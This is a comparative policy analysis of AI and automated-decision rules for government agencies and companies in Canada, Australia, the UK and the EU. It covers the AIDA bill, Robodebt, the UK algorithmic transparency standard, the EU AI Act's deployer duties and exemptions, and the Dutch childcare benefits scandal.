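Nobody can calculate it from the register, which has no field showing whether the directive applies to a system or where to find its assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggests adding links to the assessments. Das and colleagues say the register offers "visibility without contestability", because its entries describe what the technology does and how much time it should save, but rarely how officials learn to use it or what they do when it is wrong.

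The OECD notes that some of these gaps exist because officials assembled the first version of the register from existing material, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises a second version by the end of 2026. The new version is meant to cover how departments trained each model and what they do about bias. Officials were still drafting it in June 2026.

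A department that ignores the directive faces no fine. The 2023 text lets the Treasury Board take any measure the government's financial management law allows. An applicant can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal, but the court examines the decision rather than the software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected that the immigration department had used a tool called Chinook to process his application. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision, and asked only whether it was reasonable.

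Departments will soon have more systems to assess and fewer people to assess them. Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the November 2026 budget funds AI in departments while the government continues to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. The rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV will be hardest to follow where those cuts reduce the number of officers who read applications.

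### What the bill asked of companies

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law for companies. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later by regulation. In November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed writing seven classes of these systems into the bill. They covered employment, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care, courts and policing.

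A bank that used a high-impact model to score loan applicants would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks of harm and discriminatory output
- monitor whether its safeguards worked
- keep records of what it had done
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm

The minister could have ordered an audit, or told the bank to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaching these duties could have cost the bank up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum for the most serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, was C$25 million or 5%. The original bill did not require peer review or a final decision by a human, though Champagne's amendments would have added human oversight. Companies would have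 faced much heavier penalties than departments, but less specific duties.

AIDA did not apply to federal institutions. It also excluded products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies, even if a private firm had built them.

AIDA had one regulated category instead of the directive's four levels, and it did not use the directive's scoring or questionnaire. The two share some broad ideas, such as assessing risk and publishing a plain-language description. The parliamentary committee studying the bill was familiar with the directive's approach. According to openparliament.ca, one MP described the four levels at a hearing and asked why such assessments mattered. The drafters may have had a good reason not to copy the score, since a company facing fines in the millions would be tempted to skew its own answers.

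A witness at the same hearing urged Parliament to align AIDA with the directive and with procurement rules, arguing that most departments buy their AI instead of developing it (openparliament.ca). The later register does not support that claim, since Das and colleagues found that departments had developed 43% of the listed systems in-house, while outside vendors had supplied 38%. Alignment would still have helped those vendors, who would otherwise have had to comply with AIDA and separately provide whatever a department needed for its assessment.

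### Objections and the end of the bill

Technology companies complained that AIDA did not separate serious uses from trivial ones. Nicole Foster of Amazon told the committee in February 2024 that a police officer who used auto-correct while writing a traffic ticket would be using a high-impact system. This was a fair criticism of the proposed policing class. The directive largely avoids the problem by using a test of whether software assists someone's judgement, followed by a score for how much is at stake.

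Civil society groups thought the bill too weak. They objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also have policed it, and that the bill defined harm as harm to individuals, which could miss damage to whole communities. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, criticised the bill's exclusion of government, given how widely public bodies used AI.

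The researchers were right that AIDA would have left a gap. The directive, which the committee's witness said already covered government, does not apply to the tax agency or the armed forces, and it has no outside regulator or fines to enforce it. But extending the bill to departments might have duplicated much of what they already had to do.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament was suspended until March. The suspension ended the session, so every bill that had not passed died, including C-27. Companies remained subject to a federal privacy law from 2000 that has no provisions specific to AI. In 2023 the government had also published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI that companies could sign.

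Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. The next month, he said the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He did not rule out new rules but said they would come in steps, and he planned to update privacy law. Much of the government's effort has since gone into funding. In October 2026, it offered another C$500 million to help businesses adopt AI and bring Canadian products to market, according to the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario's *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (2026).

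Quebec has gone further than the federal government and applies the same rule to both sectors. Since September 2023, its public bodies and private businesses have had to tell people when software alone uses their personal information to make a decision about them. People can ask for the reasons and put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. The duty does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so a landlord who reads each file alongside a software score does not have to mention the score.

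## Australia and the United Kingdom: binding policy for departments, no AI statute for companies

Canada's bill on companies' AI died under a minority government. The governments of Australia and the United Kingdom had majorities in their lower houses, but they have not passed a general law on companies' AI either. Both have issued AI instructions to their own departments. Australia wrote its instructions soon after an inquiry into one of the world's worst failures of automated government.

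### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's income from tax records evenly into fortnightly amounts and compared them with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* explains that this went wrong for people with irregular hours. Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules). A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the other thirteen fortnights and correctly reports no income for them. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year.

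assumed income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

She owed nothing, but she had to prove it. If she did not send enough information to explain the discrepancy, the department decided that the debt was real. It could then take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued the scheme even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt and it had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. The official inquiry heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides. In June 2026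 the court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a law setting consistent rules for automation in public services. Under this recommendation, people would have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, departments would explain on their websites where they automate decisions and how, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

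The government accepted both recommendations but has not yet legislated. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) gathered views from 46 groups and individuals by January 2025. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told parliament it was still developing the framework. In September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill to show that such a framework could be legislated. The government is unlikely to support the bill, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), and the attorney-general's spokesperson said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

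Meanwhile, the Australian government has kept automating decisions. In June 2026, the Sydney university UTS (2026) criticised a bill on the national disability scheme for making automated decisions harder to oversee and removing many of the protections that apply when a human decides. It also cited recent evidence to parliament about a tool that assesses older people's care funding. According to that evidence, staff could not change the tool's decisions, which made its errors worse and left older people without human review, even if officials handled their files.

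### What the AI policy asks of Australian agencies

Australia's first binding policy on agencies' use of AI took effect in September 2024, and a stricter version replaced it on 15 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) justifies the rules by saying that government "has an elevated responsibility to adopt AI safely". The policy binds departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government, but only encourages bodies with a separate legal identity, such as the national broadcaster, to follow it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) exempts the defence portfolio, the intelligence agencies and the intelligence work of the federal police.

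Every agency must name an accountable official, who answers for how it carries out the policy, and publish a statement on its approach to AI. Further duties apply to particular uses of AI. Under the criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, a use is in scope if any of the following is true:

- its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence an administrative decision
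- the public may deal with it, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- its design involves personal, sensitive or classified data
- the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees the policy, says so

These criteria are broad enough to cover a fraud model that scores benefit claims, because it uses personal data. The model is in scope however investigators use the score, so an Australian agency could not exempt it by arguing, as an American agency might, that the score is not the principal basis for a decision.

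An Australian government agency must give each AI use covered by the policy an owner, enter it in a register and finish an impact assessment before launch. If the use is rated high-risk, a board or senior executive must take charge of it and review it at least once a year. If the agency goes ahead with a high-risk use, it must also report it to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), according to the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*. The agency does not need the DTA's permission, and it faces no fine if it ignores the policy.

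Agencies also don't have to publish the register. They send it to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) every six months, as the DTA's *Strategy and oversight* sets out. A benefit claimant can therefore read her agency's general statement about AI without learning that the agency has a fraud model. American and Canadian federal agencies publish their lists, so Australia's rules for its own agencies are weaker on this point.

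Most of these duties are only now starting. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to set up registers, appoint owners and begin assessing new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. The Department of Social Services, which handles welfare policy, reported in January 2026 that its process for assessing AI uses was still "in development", with a target date of 1 December (the ANU School of Cybernetics has a copy of the statement).

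The policy probably would not have covered Robodebt. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, and dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference. Canada's directive would fit the scheme better because it also covers fixed rules. Even so, an impact assessment might not have stopped Robodebt. Officials disregarded legal advice against the scheme, and they could have disregarded their own risk assessment too. The royal commission's idea of an outside auditor addresses that failure more directly, but the government hasn't put it into law.

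### The ten guardrails

In September 2024 the government also proposed rules for companies. Ten mandatory "guardrails" would apply to organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The government had concluded from its consultations that the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, according to the summary of the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* reported that the government was considering three ways to enact the guardrails, including a separate AI act similar to the EU's.

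The table sets the main guardrails, most of them as listed in MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI*, beside what now applies.

| | Proposed guardrails | Federal agencies now | Companies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility** | Published accountability process | Accountable official, and an owner for each in-scope use | Voluntary guidance |
| **Risk** | Risk management process | Impact assessment before launch | Voluntary guidance |
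| **Testing and monitoring** | Testing before use, then monitoring | Regular monitoring, and a yearly review if high-risk | Voluntary guidance |
| **Notice** | Telling people about AI-enabled decisions | General statement on AI, plus a privacy policy entry from 10 December 2026 | Privacy policy entry from 10 December 2026 |
| **Challenge** | A process for people affected | Existing rights of review | Existing complaint and court procedures |
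| **Outside check** | Records that third parties can assess, and a formal assessment of compliance | Register goes to the DTA | None specific to AI |

The guardrails would have gone further than the agencies' policy in two ways that matter to individuals. Someone turned down by a high-risk system would have been told that AI was involved and would have had a dedicated process for contesting the result. The agencies' policy mainly covers who is responsible within each agency.

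### Why Australia dropped them

The Australian government abandoned the guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. The plan confirmed that there would be no separate AI act, as MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* notes, and that the government would rely on existing law. The government recommends six voluntary practices to companies.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk, argues that Australia's laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection are already strong and mostly don't depend on the technology involved. It also argues that regulators know their own sectors and can respond to harms as they appear. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protection when buying AI products as when buying anything else. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if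 more regulation proved necessary.

Economic growth was another motive. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had urged it to pause work on the guardrails until the review of gaps in existing law was complete. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* describes the plan as the latest example of a government responding to fears that AI rules deter investment.

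The Australian government's two positions are hard to reconcile. In September 2024 it considered the regulatory system unfit for the risks of AI, but fifteen months later it called much the same system robust. Over that period, the politics changed more than the law did. Ed Husic, the minister who had pushed for a separate AI act, left the cabinet after the May 2025 election, and Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reports that Labor then rejected his approach.

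Some academics welcomed the decision. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia argued in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) that a court could hardly apply a definition of AI without including ordinary software. This is a difficulty for a law that imposes fines, but it doesn't justify leaving companies with voluntary guidance. A law can apply to any automated decision with serious effects, whatever software makes it, and the government intends its own framework for agencies to work this way.

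The critics' best argument is that existing law is unfinished. The ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decisions, wrote that the government's claim would be "much more credible" with a plan for its backlog of reforms, including those on privacy, consumer rights and, after Robodebt, automated decisions in government. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's national AI plan mixed* quotes David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, as saying that Labor was "abandoning AI guardrails under the guise of a delay". Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred. A letting agency that uses software to screen tenants must obey discrimination law, but it does not have to test whether the software discriminates, and a rejected tenant is unlikely to find out.

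One of the reforms in the backlog takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will require organisations to say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The rule binds federal agencies and most larger companies. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, adds that under the privacy regulator's guidance, human review of the output does not exempt a decision. The rule would have covered Robodebt, since it refers to any computer program. But the woman with the false debt would have gained only a line in a privacy policy, which she would have had to look for and which would not have mentioned her case.

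In August 2026 the government published a draft bill that would require companies to handle personal information in a "fair and reasonable" way (Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026)). It also plans to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. Neely reports that the first proposals cover large data centres and the training of the most advanced models. The letting agency neither runs a data centre nor trains a model, so these standards would not change its obligations.

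### The UK's register of algorithmic tools

Britain's central AI rule for departments, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, requires them to publish records about their algorithmic tools. The government launched the standard in 2021 as a voluntary scheme and announced in February 2024 that it would be compulsory for central departments. It also applies to public bodies at arm's length from ministers, such as agencies and regulators, if they provide services or deal directly with the public. Local councils and police forces can choose whether to publish records.

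A department must publish a record for any tool that has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. Each record begins with a short summary, in plain English, of what the tool does and why the department uses it. A longer part then explains:

- who owns the tool and who supplied it
- how it fits into the decision, what staff do with its output and how people can appeal
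- what kind of model it uses and how well it performs
- what data it uses
- what risks the department found, how it reduced them and which impact assessments it carried out

This would tell a benefit claimant far more than an Australian agency's general statement. But the standard itself requires only disclosure. It does not require a department to test a tool or reduce its risks, so a department can comply by publishing a candid account of a poor tool. Departments can also withhold information for reasons similar to those in freedom of information law, for example to protect national security or to stop people gaming a fraud check.

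Departments were slow to publish records. In November 2024, nine months after the announcement, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the scheme became compulsory. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. Departments published a batch of records in December. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records in January, and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

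Departments have added more records since then, but the total can't show how well they comply, because nobody publishes how many tools should have a record. A 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, which audits government for parliament, gives a rough idea. Of the 87 public bodies surveyed, 32 were already using AI, typically for one or two purposes each. Not all of those uses would need a record, so 33 records may have been closer to full compliance than it sounds. The UK is not unusual, since Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out their AI frameworks in only 55% of cases worldwide.

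In December 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions released an internal assessment of its software for choosing which benefit advance claims to check for fraud, in response to a freedom of information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The software had selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said that staff still made the final decision.

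In 2022, while the standard was still voluntary, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee examined algorithms in policing and the courts, found no central record of them, and called for participation to be compulsory. Ministers declined at the time. The later requirement still excludes police forces, which use some of the tools that most worried the committee.

Companies have no equivalent duty to publish. Nor do they have the statutory duty, which public bodies have had since 2011, to consider how their policies affect people with different protected characteristics, such as race and sex. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. A supermarket using the same software would have had to avoid discrimination, but would not have had to check the software for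 bias.

### The 2025 data law and the missing AI bill

UK data protection law covers both public bodies and companies. Until February 2026, they could use software alone to make a significant decision about someone only if a contract made this necessary, the law authorised it, or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that general ban with a general permission. The old limits still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

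Suppose a letting agency's software rejects a tenant without a member of staff looking at the application. Under the old rule, the agency would have had to show, for instance, that the tenant had consented. It can now rely on its own legitimate business interests, provided these outweigh the tenant's. It must also give her information about the decision and let her put her case, contest the result and have a human intervene.

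These safeguards are better than anything in Australian law, but they depend on the applicant to act after the decision has gone against her. They don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, which requires more than a clerk approving every rejection unread. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow the protection without a new act.

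The 2025 Act loosened the rules for companies more than for the benefits system, because social security law had expressly allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998. The Act also lets the police, but not companies, make an automated decision without telling the person affected if telling them would harm an investigation, as long as a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

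The same regulator enforces data protection law against companies and public bodies, and can fine either up to £17.5 million, or more for a large company. Since 2022, however, it has generally reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them, on the grounds that a fine takes money from the people who rely on their services. That reasoning is sensible, but it means the same breach usually costs a department less than a company.

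Neither Conservative nor Labour governments have passed a law specifically on companies' AI. The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for existing regulators to apply. Labour promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly postponed its bill. The planned law would not have affected the letting agency because, like Australia's standards for 2027, it concerned the firms that build advanced models.

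### Governments that could have legislated

A lack of power to legislate doesn't explain the gap in Australia or the UK, though it may explain part of the gap in the United States, where the president cannot bind companies without Congress. In the UK, Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons in 2024. Australia's Labor government won a large majority in the lower house in 2025, and in the Senate it could pass bills with the votes of the Greens, who wanted the guardrails.

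Both parliaments passed other laws on technology companies in the same period. In November 2024 the Australian parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, just over a week after the government introduced the bill and despite opposition from the platforms. The UK parliament spent eight months on the data bill, which relaxed the rules on automated decisions by companies.

In 2023 Australia's government agreed to a statute on automated decisions in its own agencies, which would place no burden on business, but the country still has no such law. Passing a law takes more time and effort than issuing an instruction, but that can't fully explain the delay. The UK has not put its transparency standard into law either. A private member's bill in the House of Lords would have required public bodies to carry out impact assessments and publish records, but it did not pass. In both countries,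 ministers left companies to existing law and kept the freedom to rewrite the rules for their own departments.

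## Europe: one law for both sectors, with extra duties and exemptions for the state

The European Union (EU) covers public bodies and companies in a single law, the AI Act. Its definition of a deployer, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a "public authority, agency or other body". A city council and a supermarket chain that buy the same software for ranking job applicants have mostly the same duties, though the council has a few more. The Act's main exemptions benefit police, border and security services.

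Neither employer has to comply with most of this yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up regulators. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows a delay of sixteen months for uses such as hiring.

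| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | Most bans, including those on social scoring and on most live facial recognition by police |
| **2 December 2026** | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| **2 December 2027** | Duties on AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending, public benefits and policing |
| **2 August 2028** | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
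| **2 August 2030** | Duties on older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For now, US federal agencies have more AI-specific duties in force than European agencies do, because the US deadline for applying the minimum practices passed in April 2026. But European data protection law already applies to both public and private employers, and it requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

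### What every deployer has to do

The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring. The developer first decides whether its product belongs on the list. The developer can conclude that a listed product is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task, unless the product profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by their personal qualities does profile them, so the council and the supermarket chain can't avoid the rules by arguing that a recruiter makes the real decision, as a US agency or a New York bank might.

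A developer that considers a listed product exempt must still enter it in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the field that summarised the developer's reasons, so a rejected applicant can no longer read them. A regulator can ask to see the full assessment.

Developers also do most of the testing. Before selling a high-risk system, they have to manage its risks, check their training data and measure its accuracy. The duties that remain for deployers appear in the European Commission's *Article 26*, an annotated version of the relevant part of the Act. The council and the chain both have to:

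- follow the developer's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any data they feed into the system is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if it creates an unacceptable risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell staff and their representatives before using the system on them
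- tell people when the system makes a decision about them or helps to make one

An applicant rejected by either employer can also ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision. Applicants to federal agencies in the United States are worse off, because the agencies do not have to tell them about hiring software at all. But New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish selection rates by race and sex, which neither European employer has to do.

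A public body that builds its own system also has the developer's duties. This could matter more to governments than to businesses such as supermarkets, because some governments build many of their own systems, as Canadian departments do.

The same software can also be high-risk for one deployer and not for another, depending on how each uses it. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. It also includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except when used to detect financial fraud. If a benefits agency and a bank buy the same fraud-flagging model, the agency's use is probably high-risk and the bank's is not.

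### The rights assessment and the register

Before the council first uses the hiring tool, it must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires the council to describe how it will use the tool, how often and for how long, and to identify who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they could suffer. The assessment must also explain how humans will oversee the tool and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

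The council sends the results to the national regulator but doesn't need its approval. It can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one the developer wrote, and must update the assessment when circumstances change. Since July 2026 the Act has also let deployers copy or refer to parts of their data protection assessment. That saves duplicate work, but an assessment of how the council handles applicants' data may barely cover whether its software ranks older applicants too low.

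Unlike the supermarket chain, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness must write a rights assessment, as must insurers that use it to assess risk or set prices for life and health cover, and private providers of public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A private hospital would therefore probably have to write an assessment for the tool that the supermarket could use without one.

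This division makes sense for services that people can't do without, but less so for jobs. An applicant whom the software wrongly ranks last loses the same chance of work whether the employer is a council or a national supermarket chain, and the chain may hire far more people.

The council must also register its use of the tool in the EU database, and it may not use a high-risk system that the developer has failed to register (European Commission's *Article 49*). The council's entry includes a summary of its rights assessment. The developer registers the tool, but the supermarket does not register its use, so the database shows an applicant that the product exists but not which companies use it. Banks and insurers don't register their use either, and their customers will normally never see the rights assessments they write.

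The article on registration has formally applied since August 2026. But public bodies have had little reason to register anything, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the deployer's duty to comply with the article start only in December 2027.

### Fines

A supermarket chain that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a chain with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A local council's maximum could be zero, because each country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*).

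EU data protection law also lets each country decide whether and how much to fine public bodies. Germany generally exempts its public authorities from fines, and Ireland caps fines at €1 million for most public bodies. The Netherlands does fine public bodies, and in 2021 its data protection regulator fined the Dutch tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using data on nationality in childcare benefits. Such a fine moves money within the state, but it also produces a public finding of fault, which an internal reprimand may not.

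The EU is lenient towards its own institutions. Its data protection supervisor can fine them at most €750,000 for breaching an ordinary duty under the Act, a twentieth of the fixed amount for companies.

The penalty for skipping a rights assessment is uncertain in both sectors. The €15 million ceiling applies only to breaches of listed articles, and the article on rights assessments isn't listed. Countries must still provide penalties for "any infringement", so they can punish a bank or a council that skips its assessment, but the amount may vary widely between countries.

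The table compares four deployers of high-risk systems under the rules due to apply from December 2027.

| | City council: hiring tool | Supermarket chain: hiring tool | Bank: credit model | Police force: tool that rates evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight, monitoring and logs** | Required | Required | Required, partly through banking rules | Required |
| **Telling people about the AI** | Required | Required | Required | Police data law applies instead |
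| **Rights assessment** | Required | None | Required | Required |
| **Registration of use** | Public | None | None | Non-public |
| **Maximum fine for a deployer's breach** | National law decides | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | National law decides |

### Exemptions for security, police and borders

The widest exemption covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so a private contractor that runs such a system for an army is exempt too. But if an intelligence service lends its face-matching software to the police for burglary cases, the Act applies to that use, because the software is no longer used exclusively for national security.

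Police, migration and border authorities have to register their high-risk systems, but in a part of the database that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can see. They also provide less information. The Commission's *Annex 8* exempts systems in these areas from the requirement to supply instructions for use, and *Annex II*, compiled by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the other database entries that do not apply to them. The authorities do not have to enter a summary of their rights assessment in the restricted section, but they still send the results to a regulator.

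The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* makes a good case for more openness. It explains that people in these situations are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide, which makes accuracy and transparency "particularly important". An asylum seeker's lawyer can hardly question the accuracy of a risk model without knowing that the border agency uses one. Smugglers or suspects could exploit details of how a system works, but that justifies withholding those details, as British departments can in their public records, and not the whole entry.

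The rules on facial recognition are harder to classify as favourable or unfavourable to the state. The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- looking for specific missing people, or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

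Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The ban, with these exceptions, applies only to law enforcement. It doesn't cover a supermarket that scans shoppers' faces to catch thieves, although data protection law generally prevents the supermarket from doing so without their explicit consent.

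Police have more freedom when they search recorded images. If they are looking for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must ask a court or similar authority for approval within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from verifiable facts about the offence, so they could compare a thief's face from a shop's camera with a database. They cannot take a decision with adverse legal effects based on the match alone, and they must report to the regulators each year on how they use such systems.

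Another exemption applies to the rule that at least two competent people must confirm a biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exemption is the hardest to defend, because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

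### Older systems

High-risk systems already on sale before 2 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Act unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption can last indefinitely for private deployers. But developers and deployers of systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The 2026 amendments clarified that the test depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale. If a developer launches its hiring software in mid-2027, the supermarket could buy a copy in 2029 and still be exempt, as long as the design has not changed. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid improving their products afterwards.

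The council might escape the 2030 deadline too, because its hiring tool may not count as intended for public authorities. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its developer writes in the instructions and sales material. A model built to assess benefit claims is obviously intended for public authorities, but the developer of an ordinary hiring tool could argue that it sells to employers in general.

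The amendments postponed the start date but did not change the 2030 deadline, so public bodies will have two years and eight months between the two dates instead of four years. AI components of the EU's large shared databases for borders, visas and asylum have slightly longer. Those that go into service before August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030.

### Two changes between the drafts

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned social scoring only "by public authorities or on their behalf". Two months later the EU's data protection regulators objected that social media and cloud companies also held enough personal data to score people, and called for a ban on all social scoring. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, extended the ban to companies in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament did the same in June 2023,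 and it reached a deal with the Council that December (European Sources Online).

The final ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics if the scores lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord could not reject a tenant because of a score based on her social media posts, for example, but a bank can still refuse a loan because of missed repayments. Texas lawmakers moved in the opposite direction and dropped companies from their ban.

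The EU extended the ban on social scoring to companies before any public authority had to comply with it, so legislators could not learn from how it worked in government. The ban was also easy to extend, because few European companies openly ran anything they would have called social scoring.

The rights assessment changed in the other direction, and Parliament's version would have been far more expensive for companies. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position included an assessment. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required one from nearly every deployer of a high-risk system, including the supermarket, with an exception for critical infrastructure. Deployers would have had to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, although small firms could skip this. They would also have had to give up a system if they could not find a plan to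 reduce the risks they had identified.

In September 2023, more than 100 academics appealed to negotiators to keep the fundamental rights impact assessment for both sectors. In the provisional final text, the assessment covered public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders and insurers, according to *Fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024) on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. Negotiators had dropped the duty to involve affected people and the rule against using a system whose risks the deployer could not reduce. The blog also warned that nobody had yet produced an effective method for turning a technical description of a system into an analysis of something as abstract as fundamental rights.

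That warning is a reason to start with fewer deployers, but not to choose public ones. A local council has no better method for the assessment than a supermarket, and often has fewer specialists. The result looks like a compromise between Parliament, which wanted to include almost all deployers, and governments, which had not asked for an assessment at all. They settled on the deployers that were hardest to leave out, and Europe had recently seen why benefits agencies were among them.

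### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 to 2019, its benefits office used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud. Officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that officials got no explanation of why the model had selected a file.

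Once officials were examining a family, a small mistake could be ruinous. For example, a mother might have paid €12,000 for childcare and received €10,000 in benefit, but be able to prove only €1,800 of the €2,000 she had to pay herself. The office would treat her as entitled to nothing and demand the whole €10,000 back, not just the missing €200. If it also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it would refuse her a normal payment plan.

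Parents lost their homes, jobs and relationships because of these debts. Early estimates put the number of families at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, was published in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

The model was only one of the causes. It influenced whom officials investigated, but the rule that one error cancelled the whole benefit came from the office's reading of the law. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Many families came to the office's attention in other ways than through the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office for stopping payments to 232 families because its investigators suspected their childminding agency.

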